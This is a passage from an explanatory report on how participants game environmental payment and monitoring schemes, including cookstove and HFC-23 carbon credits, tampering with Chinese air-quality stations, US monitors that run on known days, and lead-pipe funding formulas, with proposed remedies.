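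A registry can also hold back some credits until an independent survey confirms the claim. Verra already keeps a similar reserve for forest projects, but its *FAQs for Review Procedures* explains that the reserve covers accidental losses, such as fires, and not credits issued in excess. In the example, the registry would have to hold back 30 per cent of the credits to be sure of recovering the 120,000 false ones. If it kept them for a year and the developer borrowed at 10 per cent, the delay would cost the developer $60,000, six times the cost of surveying all 200 households. Checking before issue is therefore cheaper where a survey can settle the question. Holding back credits is more useful when stoves may break later or the developer may go out of business.

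Customers can also impose their own penalty. After Verra reinstated the reviewed projects, the exchange Climate Impact X refused to accept their credits in its standard cookstove contracts (*CIX will not reinstate C-Quest Capital projects to CIX Cookstoves X*, 2025). The refusal also affected correctly issued credits and a company that had by then replaced its management.

### Making the buyer responsible

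A company that buys credits voluntarily has little reason to investigate them, because a false credit supports its climate claims as well as a true one until somebody exposes it. Oil refiners in the United States, by contrast, must replace any false renewable fuel credit they use, even if they bought it in good faith. Fuel producers generate these credits, and refiners must hand them in each year to show that they have met their quotas.

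The rule did not prevent fraud at first. The owner of Clean Green Fuel, a Maryland company, went to prison for selling more than 32 million credits for biodiesel that the company never made. Refiners that had bought the credits had to replace them and faced penalties. Checking whether the company had a working plant would have exposed the fraud.

The same rule would give a buyer of cookstove credits a reason to pay for a survey. Suppose the buyer sees a one-in-ten chance that 30 per cent of a project's credits are false. It expects to replace 3 per cent of what it buys, which adds 15 cents to the cost of each credit bought. A $10,000 survey that removed this risk would pay for itself on a purchase of about 67,000 credits. Smaller buyers would have to share the cost, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

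Buyer liability can also hurt honest sellers. After the biodiesel frauds, refiners became wary of small producers, whose credits were not worth the effort of checking. The US Environmental Protection Agency responded with a voluntary scheme in which approved independent auditors inspect producers. Buyers of the inspected credits have a defence against penalties if the credits turn out to be false.

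Holder (2026), in *IETA*, reports that the carbon industry trade body of that name has called on governments to give companies that buy high-quality credits more protection, through a "safe harbour" from lawsuits. The effect would depend on what a buyer had to do to qualify. If a registry's certificate were enough, buyers would have no more reason to check credits than they do now. If they had to buy credits that an independent surveyor had tested, the protection would encourage testing, as the fuel scheme does.

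### False data and generous formulas

Verra corrected C-Quest's credits to the number its formula allowed, but that number may also have been too high. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined projects that used five cookstove formulas and found that the sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as it should have, according to Down To Earth. C-Quest's 22 reviewed projects received about 1.5 times what the formula allowed, so in this sector the choice of formula may matter more than the fraud. The two figures come from different sets of projects, so they cannot simply be multiplied together.

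The Berkeley researchers attribute most of the excess to three causes:

- Projects overstated how many households adopted the stoves and how often they used them.
- They underestimated how much people went on using their old stoves.
- They overestimated the effect of wood collection on forests. Using old or default values for the share of wood that does not regrow inflated credits 2.3 times.

One formula lets surveyors ask whether a household used the stove in the past week or month. A "yes" counts as full use for the whole period, even if the household cooked most of its meals on the old fire, so the developer can report every answer honestly and still receive too many credits.

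The researchers relied largely on published studies of stove use, so a single developer can fairly object that its own stoves may do better than the average, and can support this with measurements. The objection is less convincing as a defence of the whole sector, since not every project can be better than average. Developers who followed an approved formula can also truthfully say that they broke no rule, which is relevant to their honesty but doesn't show how many tonnes of emissions they saved.

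Meters deal with part of the problem, because their readings do not depend on a household's memory or a surveyor's honesty. In the Berkeley study, the formula that tracks stoves and fuel with meters was the most accurate, but it still gave 1.5 times the correct number of credits. A meter cannot measure what the household would have burned without the new stove, and a meter on the new stove does not show whether the household still uses the old one.

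Koko Networks, which sold ethanol cooking fuel in Kenya, shows that a developer can lose its business over disputed carbon savings without having invented any data. Its automated fuel dispensers recorded each sale, and it relied on carbon revenue to keep prices low. The company closed in early 2026 after the Kenyan government withheld the authorisation it needed to sell its credits abroad. Its sales records could show how much ethanol customers had bought, but not how much charcoal they would otherwise have burned or how much of that charcoal came from wood that would not regrow.

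A similar argument surrounds the first credits under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which created a carbon market supervised by the United Nations. They came from a cookstove project in Myanmar, and the dispute is about the assumptions behind the calculation, not forged survey forms. To settle it, the principal has to choose the baseline and default values itself, or leave the choice to someone who earns nothing from the credits.

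## HFC-23 credits: producing more waste gas in order to destroy it

C-Quest earned excess credits by falsifying its data. Some chemical factories earned them with largely accurate data by producing more waste gas than necessary and then being paid to destroy it.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. It has no major commercial use, so unregulated factories usually release it into the air. The crediting rules counted each kilogram of HFC-23 as 11,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The waste rate, which is the weight of HFC-23 produced per unit of HCFC-22, is usually between 1.4 and 4 per cent. Operators can lower this rate by adjusting the process and can incinerate the HFC-23 that still forms.

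Two schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, paid refrigerant plants to destroy HFC-23. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries sell credits to richer countries. Joint Implementation allowed the same trade between countries that had emissions targets. By April 2011, 19 refrigerant plants had received 277 million CDM credits, 48 per cent of all those issued, according to a paper by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011).

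### What a kilogram of waste was worth

At an illustrative price of 10 euros a credit, destroying one kilogram of HFC-23 earned 11.7 credits, or 117 euros. The UNFCCC paper puts the cost of destruction at $0.20 to $0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even at 0.50 euros a tonne, destroying a kilogram cost only about 6 euros.

At a waste rate of 3 per cent, each kilogram of refrigerant therefore earned the factory credits worth about 3.50 euros. This could be more than the refrigerant itself was worth. Its price in China fell in 2008 from 15 yuan a kilogram to 8, or roughly 0.80 euros, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to the UN to change the crediting rules. After China's 65 per cent tax on the credit revenue, the factory still kept about 1.20 euros per kilogram of refrigerant.

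A factory could earn more by making more refrigerant or by letting the waste rate rise. With a higher waste rate, each extra kilogram of HFC-23 used materials that could have made about 1.2 kilograms of refrigerant, so the factory gave up a euro or two of sales to gain 117 euros of credits.

In 2004 the consultancy ICF asked the UN to credit waste rates of no more than 2 per cent, and in 2005 Germany's Öko-Institut warned that credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant. The CDM excluded new plants and set two limits for existing ones. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in a base period between 2000 and 2004, and only on a waste rate up to its lowest annual rate in that period or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

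### Production that followed the crediting rules

Carbon Market Watch examined 163 monitoring reports from these plants. Before the scheme, waste rates had varied widely from year to year. Once credits were available, eleven plants ran steadily at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. An operator had nothing to gain by raising the rate much further and would lose credits by lowering it.

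Production also followed the annual crediting limit. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached the limit, then cut back, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. *Note on AM0001*, by the UN's technical advisers on the CDM Methodologies Panel, found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached the limit.

Two plants also had periods when they could earn no credits because they had used up their allowance, and both had much lower waste rates in those months. The Changshu Haike plant in China averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, with output at its usual level. Its lowest rate in the base period had been 1.64 per cent. If the plant would have averaged 1.1 per cent without the scheme, a third of the waste it could earn credits for existed only because of the credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives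 under the CDM*, reports the same contrast between periods with and without credits.

Two plants are a small sample, and the panel pointed out that waste rates also vary with plant load and catalyst age. Operators have a commercial reason to keep the rate down, since waste uses up fluorine. But chance variation would not keep each of eleven plants just above its own limit.

### The Russian plants

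Evidence from Russia is stronger because the rules changed while the plants were running. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two sites. Each site made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an industrial gas with a warming factor of 23,900. Two of the projects applied the CDM's limits in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 they dropped the limits, backdating the change to the start of 2010. The third project, approved in 2011–12, never had any limits.

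In a separate study, which the longer report summarises, Schneider and Kollmuss compared the plants' monitoring data with their historical and projected waste. In the two projects that dropped the limits, waste of both gases jumped in the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reached, and stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates rather than higher output. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the waste rate for SF6 at one plant reached 16.9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent historically.

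The researchers estimate that 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without limits, were excess. At 10 euros each, the excess credits would have been worth about 300 million euros.

An unrelated change could explain a jump in waste at one plant, but it is much harder to explain why waste rose at every plant just when extra waste began to earn credits. This pattern does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud", and reports that Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation.

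As a safeguard, Joint Implementation required a country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued. A country with no spare allowances would therefore have to cut emissions elsewhere if it issued false credits. Russia had far more allowances than it needed, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, so its government lost nothing by issuing excess credits.

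### In defence of the credits

HFC-23 projects did destroy gas that would otherwise have gone into the air, and the limits sometimes left real reductions unpaid. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) weighed the two effects for eleven Chinese plants and one Mexican plant from 2006 to 2013 by comparing each plant's credits with three estimates of what it would have emitted without the CDM. The table gives their results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the case they consider closest to what happened.

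| Assumed emissions without credits | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Net increase in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues conclude that the two effects probably cancelled out. They know of no plant in a developing country that installed an incinerator outside the CDM. This makes the low estimate, which is the most damaging result, less likely, because it assumes that incinerators would have spread without credits.

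However, the intermediate estimate rests on one expert's view of how a typical plant would have grown. It assumes that emissions would have risen by a quarter by 2007 and then stayed level, so it does not allow for plants cutting their waste rates, as Changshu Haike did when it could earn no credits. The results range from an increase of about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a reduction of 503 million, almost entirely because of different assumptions about what plants would have emitted without credits, which nobody observed. The defence also does not cover the Russian plants after they dropped the limits.

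### Why an audit finds nothing wrong

An auditor can check the incinerator's meter, test the gas and compare the quantity burned with the claim. The two will match, because the plant did burn the excess waste gas. More audits or heavier fines will not help, just as they do not help with the landowner who fells trees so that the regrowth counts as new storage.

An auditor who objected would have to show that the plant could have produced less waste, and the operator could answer that the catalyst was old or the load unusual. Even if the auditor won that argument, the crediting rules did not forbid a high waste rate.

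The Russian audits also had ordinary weaknesses. One audit firm confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the plants had been burning some HFC-23 before the projects began. A second firm confirmed revised documents stating that they had burned none. The second firm also approved reports in which a plant burned more HFC-23 than it had generated. Better auditors would have caught these errors, but they would not have caught the production of extra waste gas.

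Comparing a project's claims with other records can at least raise suspicion. Russia's national inventory put SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the two SF6 projects began, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year.

### Lower limits and fixed benchmarks

A limit on the credited waste rate removes the incentive to produce extra waste only if it is lower than the rate the plant would choose without credits. Each kilogram of waste earns 117 euros up to the limit and nothing beyond it. The CDM's limits were too high at plants that could have improved on their own past performance.

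The CDM's board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010. The Methodologies Panel then proposed a limit of 1 or 1.4 per cent, according to CDM Watch (2011), and the next version of the rules used 1 per cent. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2 per cent. The table shows how each limit affects a plant that produces 3 per cent waste and burns all of it at a cost of 0.50 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, when credits sell for 10 euros each.

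| Highest credited waste rate | Credits per kg of refrigerant | Profit after burning the waste | Credit price that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €3.51 | €3.33 | €0.50 |
| 1% | €1.17 | €0.99 | €1.50 |
| 0.2% | €0.23 | €0.06 | €7.50 |

A limit of 1 per cent gives hardly any plant a reason to raise its waste rate. But it still leaves a profit of almost 1 euro on each kilogram of refrigerant, more than its lowest price in China in 2008, so a plant could gain by making refrigerant that nobody wanted. A limit of 0.2 per cent almost removes this incentive too, but it makes building an incinerator unprofitable if the credit price falls below 7.50 euros. Plants that already had an incinerator could keep running it for far less.

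Exceptions to a limit can create new ways to exploit it. In *Approaches for AM0001*, the panel considered raising the limit from 1 to 1.2 per cent for plants that also burned the waste from production lines outside the scheme, provided the CO2 equivalent of this waste at least matched the extra credits. Suppose a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant on lines in the scheme and 2,000 tonnes on another line with 2 per cent waste. The higher limit would bring 702,000 extra credits, but the other line's waste is equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of CO2. The plant could qualify by raising that line's waste rate to 3 per cent, which would produce 20 tonnes of unnecessary waste and earn it 7 million euros. The panel therefore recommended a minimum size for the other line.

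A fixed benchmark applies the same baseline to every plant, so no plant can raise it by polluting more. Joint Implementation projects at nitric acid plants, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, used both fixed benchmarks and baselines based on each plant's history. Most western European governments set the baseline at 1.85 to 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, taken from EU standards. A German operator sued for a baseline of 4.5 kilograms and lost. Most eastern European projects used the plant's own past emissions, which ranged from about 4 to 13 kilograms per tonne.

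Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the western benchmarks probably gave plants fewer credits than they had earned. Undercrediting protects the buyer but can discourage plants from participating. A plant that cut its emissions from 8 kilograms to 1 would earn credits for 7 kilograms if measured against its own past emissions, but for only 0.85 under the lower benchmark. One common technique costs an average of 0.89 euros a tonne, so a plant using it would need a credit price of about 7.30 euros to break even under the lower benchmark.

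### Choosing the base period

When a principal uses past performance, how easily participants can manipulate it depends on details such as when the programme is announced. The UN announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003, but the base period ran until the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Michael Wara (2008) that plants increased their emissions during those years.

The production limit was easier to inflate than the waste limit, because it used the year in which a plant produced the most. An extra tonne of refrigerant in that year let the plant earn credits on one more tonne every year afterwards. At a waste rate of 3 per cent, this was worth about 3,500 euros a year, or almost 25,000 over a seven-year crediting period. The waste limit used the year with the lowest waste rate, so a plant could raise it only by wasting more in every year that counted. The simplest protection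 is to use years that ended before anyone knew about the programme. Even then, the baseline becomes too high if demand later falls, since a plant can still earn credits by producing at its old level.

### Bans and direct payment

Buyers can also refuse the credits. New Zealand's emissions trading scheme excluded them from December 2012 and the European Union's from May 2013. A ban removes both the incentive to produce waste gas and the payment for destroying it. If all the CDM plants had responded by switching off their incinerators, they would have released about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

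Taxing the credits doesn't remove the incentive to produce extra waste gas unless the tax takes nearly all the revenue. After China's 65 per cent tax, a kilogram of HFC-23 still earned the factory about 41 euros and cost about 6 euros to destroy. A more promising option, listed in the UNFCCC paper, is to issue the credits to someone else, such as the host government, which then reimburses the operator's costs. The operator would gain nothing from extra waste, although the government might.

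The principal could also pay for the incinerators directly, or require them by law. Munnings and colleagues put the initial investment at about $13.6 million per plant. If each plant's running costs were $350,000 a year, the top of the UNFCCC's range, 19 plants would have cost about $325 million over ten years. The 540 million credits those plants had received by July 2015 would have been worth $5.4 billion at $10 each. Direct payment is much cheaper here because one known device destroys almost all the gas. Direct payment also needs no baseline, only a check that the incinerator is running. But someone still has to provide the money, and a legal requirement needs a government willing to enforce it.

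### Paying for a difference

A carbon credit pays for the difference between actual emissions and the baseline, which is an assumption about what emissions would have been without the programme. An audit can measure only the actual emissions.

A small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the payment. Suppose a programme that pays for standing forest covers 10,000 hectares and assumes that 300 would be cleared in a year without it. Satellites show that 100 were cleared, so the owner is credited with saving 200. If only 150 would have been cleared without the programme, the owner saved 50 and is paid four times what is due. The baseline was wrong by only 1.5 per cent of the forest's area, and even a perfect satellite image would not reveal the error.

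The owner need not have manipulated anything. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) studies the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays landowners $1.6 to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production, usually for about ten years. Landowners bid for contracts in an auction, and the government accepts bids that score above a cut-off.

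Bidders just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, except that they receive a contract. Aspelund and Russo used satellite data to compare how the two groups used their land afterwards, and divided the difference by the amount of land put under contract. Only a quarter of the winners at the cut-off changed their land use because of the contract, and the rest would have left the land unfarmed anyway. Near the cut-off, each acre the programme actually took out of farming therefore cost about four times the contract price.

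This method measures the average effect of a contract but doesn't identify which landowners would have conserved without one. The principal could cut every payment by three quarters, but that would mainly drive away owners who give up a crop by signing, because those who never meant to plant one lose little and can accept a low price.

The auction has the same weakness. Among rejected bidders, those who had asked for less money were more likely to leave their land unfarmed even without a contract, so by choosing low bids the government tends to pay landowners it does not need to pay.

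Aspelund and Russo propose scoring bids partly on how likely the landowner is to farm without a contract, as predicted from soil productivity and the type of contract requested. They estimate that this would add $284 million to the benefits of each auction, compared with $126 million under the existing rules. Soil productivity is a useful predictor because a landowner cannot easily change it. If the score rewarded recent planting instead, some landowners would have a reason to plough land just before they bid, much as a refrigerant plant could gain by raising its output in the base period.

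## Automatic pollution monitors in China and the United States

The HFC-23 plants had largely accurate meters but received excess credits because the payment rules were wrong. With outdoor air pollution, governments first had to obtain accurate readings. China and the United States have both moved from manual measurement towards instruments that record pollution automatically. These instruments remove the chance to write down a false number, but people still control the air around them, when they run and how gaps in their data are treated.

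### Why Chinese officials wanted low readings

Since 2005 China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, as Fisman, Wang and Ye explain in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). It also judges them on economic growth, which can suffer if they shut down polluting factories. A falsely low pollution reading lets a leader meet the environmental target without losing output. The reward is a better chance of promotion, rather than the payment offered in other programmes.

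Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, estimated how inaccurate pollution readings in Chinese cities were before automation. The cities automated their monitors on different days. In 654 comparisons, the researchers looked for a jump in recorded pollution on the day of the switch, when actual pollution should not have changed. Recorded PM10, which covers particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the earlier ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Technical differences between the old and new equipment could explain some of that gap. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that they had protected themselves too little because of the low readings.

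Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that automatic monitors also led officials to take more action against local polluters, and that pollution fell. Officials with performance incentives drove these effects. Such incentives can therefore lead officials to reduce pollution or to falsify data, depending partly on which is easier.

### Tampering with the station

After automation, city environment bureaus still ran and maintained the stations. A common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which lowers fine-particle readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. An app showed them their area's air quality and ranking in real time, so they could remove the cotton when readings fell too low and put it back when pollution rose.

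A court later convicted officials in the Xi'an case of damaging a computer information system and sentenced them to between one and two years in prison. The cotton had corrupted the data before it reached the computer, so the officials did not need to alter the software.

An instrument outside the officials' control can expose this kind of tampering. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared local governments' readings in five cities with those from US diplomatic monitors and found signs of misreporting between 2015 and 2017, mainly on days of high pollution.

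In 2016 the environment ministry took over the stations from the cities and hired six firms to run them. The ministry paid the firms itself, and no firm ran stations in its home city. These rules resemble the safeguards for auditors in the Gujarat trial. But a firm could still sell other equipment and services to a city whose stations it ran.

Fisman and colleagues found that cities began to buy more from the firms that monitored them. The chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the other five firms. In 2015 the average chance of a contract between a city and a firm in their sample had been 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

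After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings at its stations fell, while satellite estimates did not change. The city also took less action against air pollution from factories within 15 kilometres of a station. The researchers estimate that collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in these cities.

The cities chose whether to sign these contracts, and those that signed were more polluted to begin with, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Satellite estimates are also less precise than ground readings. However, a real clean-up would not explain why cities took less action against nearby polluters just as the readings improved.

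As with the Gujarat auditors, the expected loss from being caught has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If a side contract earns a firm 500,000 yuan and checks expose false readings one time in ten, the firm must lose at least 5 million yuan when caught. The ministry could instead forbid firms from selling to the cities they monitor, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that a ban would have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

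### Filling in the missing hours

Even a tamper-proof monitor can stop recording, so the principal has to decide what number to enter for the missing hours. The US Acid Rain Program requires power plants to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Plants can trade these allowances. Continuous monitors measure the emissions from their chimneys.

Federal rules fill gaps in the data with higher values when the monitor has been less reliable. If the monitor has worked at least 95 per cent of the time, the rules fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings on either side. They usually fill a longer gap with a value near the top of the plant's recent readings. If the monitor has worked between 80 and 90 per cent of the time, they assign every missing hour the highest value from the last 720 hours of valid data. Below 80 per cent, they assign each missing hour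 the highest concentration the plant could produce.

Suppose a plant emits 1 ton an hour for 90 per cent of the time and 3 tons an hour for the rest, an average of 1.2 tons an hour. An allowance costs $200. The monitor breaks down and will miss 100 typical hours unless the plant pays $10,000 for a quick repair. The table shows how the value entered for each missing hour affects whether the plant pays for the repair and whether it switches off a working monitor when emissions are high.

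| Tons entered per missing hour | Allowance cost saved by the repair | Gain from switching off for 100 high-emission hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$24,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.2 (the average) | $0 | $36,000 |
| 3 (the highest) | $36,000 | $0 |

If the rule fills gaps with the highest value, the repair saves the plant more than three times its cost. If the rule uses the average, the plant would spend $10,000 on the repair and save nothing, and it could make $36,000 by switching off the monitor at the right times. An average is fair only when gaps occur at random, and here the plant can choose when they occur.

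Filling gaps with the highest value penalises honest plants. Ten hours of unavoidable breakdown would cost this plant $3,600 more than its expected emissions justify. The actual rule avoids this by treating short gaps leniently when a monitor is reliable, but that leaves some room for abuse. A plant could hide an hour of high emissions between two ordinary ones, and gaps in 5 per cent of the year would add up to 438 hours.

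If a plant always switched off its monitor when emissions were high, its records would contain no high readings with which to fill the gaps. Filling them with the highest concentration the plant could produce solves this, but the rule requires this value only when the monitor has been off for more than a fifth of the time.

An unfavourable default also makes a forged measurement more valuable. In China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, power plants that had not tested the carbon content of their coal had to use a default well above the typical figure. Suppose a plant emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the default puts its emissions at 5 million. If allowances cost 50 yuan per tonne, a genuine test saves the plant 50 million yuan, and so does a forged test with the same result.

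In March 2022 the environment ministry named firms that had faked coal samples or falsified test reports. It also lowered the default by about 8 per cent that year, which made forgery less profitable but also weakened the incentive to test.

Under regulations in force since May 2024, the authorities can confiscate a company's gains from falsified emissions data and add a fine of five to ten times those gains. A company that is caught therefore loses 6 to 11 times what it gained, so a detection rate of 9 to 17 per cent is enough to deter it. The regulator could raise the detection rate by making plants keep part of each coal sample under seal and retesting a random selection of the sealed portions.

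### Monitors that run on known days

The Clean Air Act requires US counties to keep particulates in the air below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules and it can lose federal money for highways. Many monitoring sites collect particulates on a filter that a technician has to change by hand. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites run only one day in six, on dates it published before the year began. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

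In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on average when the monitors were off. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when pollution had been far below the limit.

A six-day cycle does not follow the working week, so ordinary routines are unlikely to explain why pollution was lower on the days scheduled for monitoring. Zou found no such gap around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. When monitors that ran every sixth day closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days they would have run. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitoring days rather than moving them to other days.

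Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. When the air is bad, they issue warnings and ask people to drive less and use less energy. These warnings were 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitoring day, but the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can change their production schedules.

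Zou found no significant gap around sites that monitored one day in three, which suggested that monitoring every third day instead of every sixth might remove most of the problem. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) casts doubt on this. Using data from 2014 to 2020, it found that pollution at one-in-three-day sites was about 9 per cent higher on off-days. Its result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive.

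The two studies cover different years and use different pollution estimates. The inspector general found no proof of misconduct at any particular site. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

The inspector general also found that pollution was about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off. These monitors have no scheduled days off, but state and local agencies can stop them for maintenance, and generally have to report only 75 per cent of scheduled readings. If a site had 75 days at 8 micrograms of fine particulates per cubic metre and 25 days at 20, its true average would be 11, above the annual limit of 9. An agency that could predict the 25 bad days and schedule maintenance for them would record an average of 8.

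Real forecasts are less accurate than this, and the inspector general found no improper use of maintenance codes. But the EPA would have trouble noticing such misuse. When it audited the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency in 2024, it examined about 20 data points in detail. Over the three years the audit covered, the monitoring agency would have entered roughly 446,000 data points for fine particulates alone.

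The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. State and local agencies still receive it, even though Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that local governments time their actions to it. Anyone who learns two consecutive sampling dates can also predict the rest, because the cycle is regular.

Random sampling dates would work better than a fixed cycle. Suppose a factory saves $1,000 a day by leaving its pollution controls off and faces a penalty if caught by a monitor. If it knows the sampling days, it can leave the controls off for five days in six without risk, however large the penalty. If the regulator secretly picks one day in six at random, a $6,000 penalty is enough to deter the factory. The EPA kept a fixed cycle because it made technicians' visits cheaper, so random dates would add some cost.

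Polluters can still manipulate the readings from continuous monitors if they can see them as they arrive. In 2017 Texas gave a company access to data from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a media report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions and keep the readings down. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after receiving the same kind of allegation. Releasing the data after a delay would still inform the public but make the data much less useful to a polluter.

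### When measuring more reduces the payment

The same problem arises when a government pays for documented need. The United States is distributing $15 billion among its states to replace lead water pipes. *Don't look now* reconstructs the formula, which counts each documented lead pipe as one and each pipe of unknown material as a fraction equal to the share of lead pipes among the state's documented pipes.

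Suppose a state has 2,000 documented lead pipes, 8,000 documented pipes of other materials, and 10,000 pipes of unknown material. Each unknown counts as 0.2 of a lead pipe, so the state's total is 4,000. It then investigates 1,000 of the unknowns and finds that 100 are lead. This raises documented lead to 2,100 but lowers lead's share of documented pipes to about 19 per cent, so the 9,000 remaining unknowns count as only 1,718. Investigating therefore lowers the state's total to 3,818. If 300 of the 1,000 had been lead, the total would have risen to about 4,182.

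The paper could measure this effect in eight states that receive more than the guaranteed minimum. Investigating a pipe clearly lowered the state's expected funding in three of them, by about $30 to $76 a year, and did not clearly raise it in any. The paper calculated the incentive but could not establish whether states had investigated fewer pipes as a result.

Under the paper's theorem, no fixed formula that uses only the inventory a state files can both direct money towards lead and leave the expected payment unchanged when the state investigates its unknown pipes. For example, two states could file identical inventories even though 10 per cent of the unknown pipes are lead in one and 30 per cent are lead in the other. If the formula pays 1 for a lead pipe and nothing for a non-lead pipe, it would have to pay 0.1 for each unknown pipe in the first state and 0.3 in the second, but it must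 pay both states the same amount because their inventories are identical. A single payment per unknown pipe could be neutral in both states only if lead and non-lead pipes earned the same amount, and then the formula would not direct money towards lead.

This result is narrower than the paper's summary, which says that such formulas cannot pay for need without punishing measurement. A formula that gave no credit for unknown pipes would pay for lead pipes and reward every discovery of one. The paper acknowledges that this would fix the incentive, but objects that it would take money from water systems serving vulnerable people, which tend to have more unknown pipes.

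Giving unknown pipes no credit is like entering the highest emissions for a missing hour, because both fill the gap with the value least favourable to the party that could have measured. A power company can usually afford to repair its monitor, but a poor town may not have the money to dig up its pipes. The principal can pay for the investigation separately, and the paper proposes a bonus for each pipe a state identifies, whether or not it is lead.

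The theorem also does not apply when the formula uses information from outside the inventory. The paper proposes inspecting a random sample of pipes in each state and crediting the unknown ones at the rate of lead found among them. It estimates that this would take about 63,500 inspections nationally, including inspections of pipes missing from the inventories, and cost 1.23 per cent of one year's funding.

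### Records that nobody can secretly alter

A blockchain is a shared record designed so that no single party can change an entry unnoticed. It can show that a reading has not changed since a participant submitted it, but not that the reading was correct.

*Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* illustrates the difference with a simulation of 100 participants who can exaggerate their contributions. The last three rows of the table add audits, penalties and escrow of half the reward.

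| Rules | Average exaggeration, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Reports within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 0.334 | Under 0.1% |
| Blockchain alone | 0.334 | Under 0.1% |
| Blockchain with 30% of reports audited | 0.177 | 45% |
| Blockchain with 50% audited | 0.043 | 87% |
| Blockchain with 70% audited | 0.001 | 99.8% |

The first two rows are identical because the simulation gives participants the same payoffs in both. The simulation therefore shows why a secure record is not enough, but it does not test how people respond to one. In practice, a blockchain could deter some fraud by making later changes easier to detect. If C-Quest's surveyors had entered each household's answers directly into a blockchain, the accounting team could not have altered them later without leaving a trace. The blockchain would not have exposed answers that were false when entered, or stoves that staff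 repaired just before a survey. In Xi'an, it would have preserved the distorted readings from the blocked samplers.

Comparing several sources helps only if they can fail independently. For example, three copies of a reading from the same blocked sampler will match even though the reading is wrong.

A tamper-evident record can, however, stop a participant from choosing which items an auditor checks. *Don't look now* proposes that a water system first publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the system's list of pipes. The agency then publishes a random number that neither side controls, and a fixed calculation uses it to set the order of inspection. The water system can do the digging itself, but it cannot pick easy addresses or swap an awkward one for another of its choice. The inspection method must still be able to find lead. Some pipes have a lead lining, which an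 inspector who looks only at the outside will miss.

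## Farm payments by habitat score in Ireland and Germany

Someone who knows what to look for usually has to walk across a meadow to judge its condition, so schemes that pay farmers for good habitat depend on that person's judgement and honesty. In Ireland, a trained adviser hired by the farmer scores most of the land. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, farmers record the plants themselves.

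### How a field earns its score

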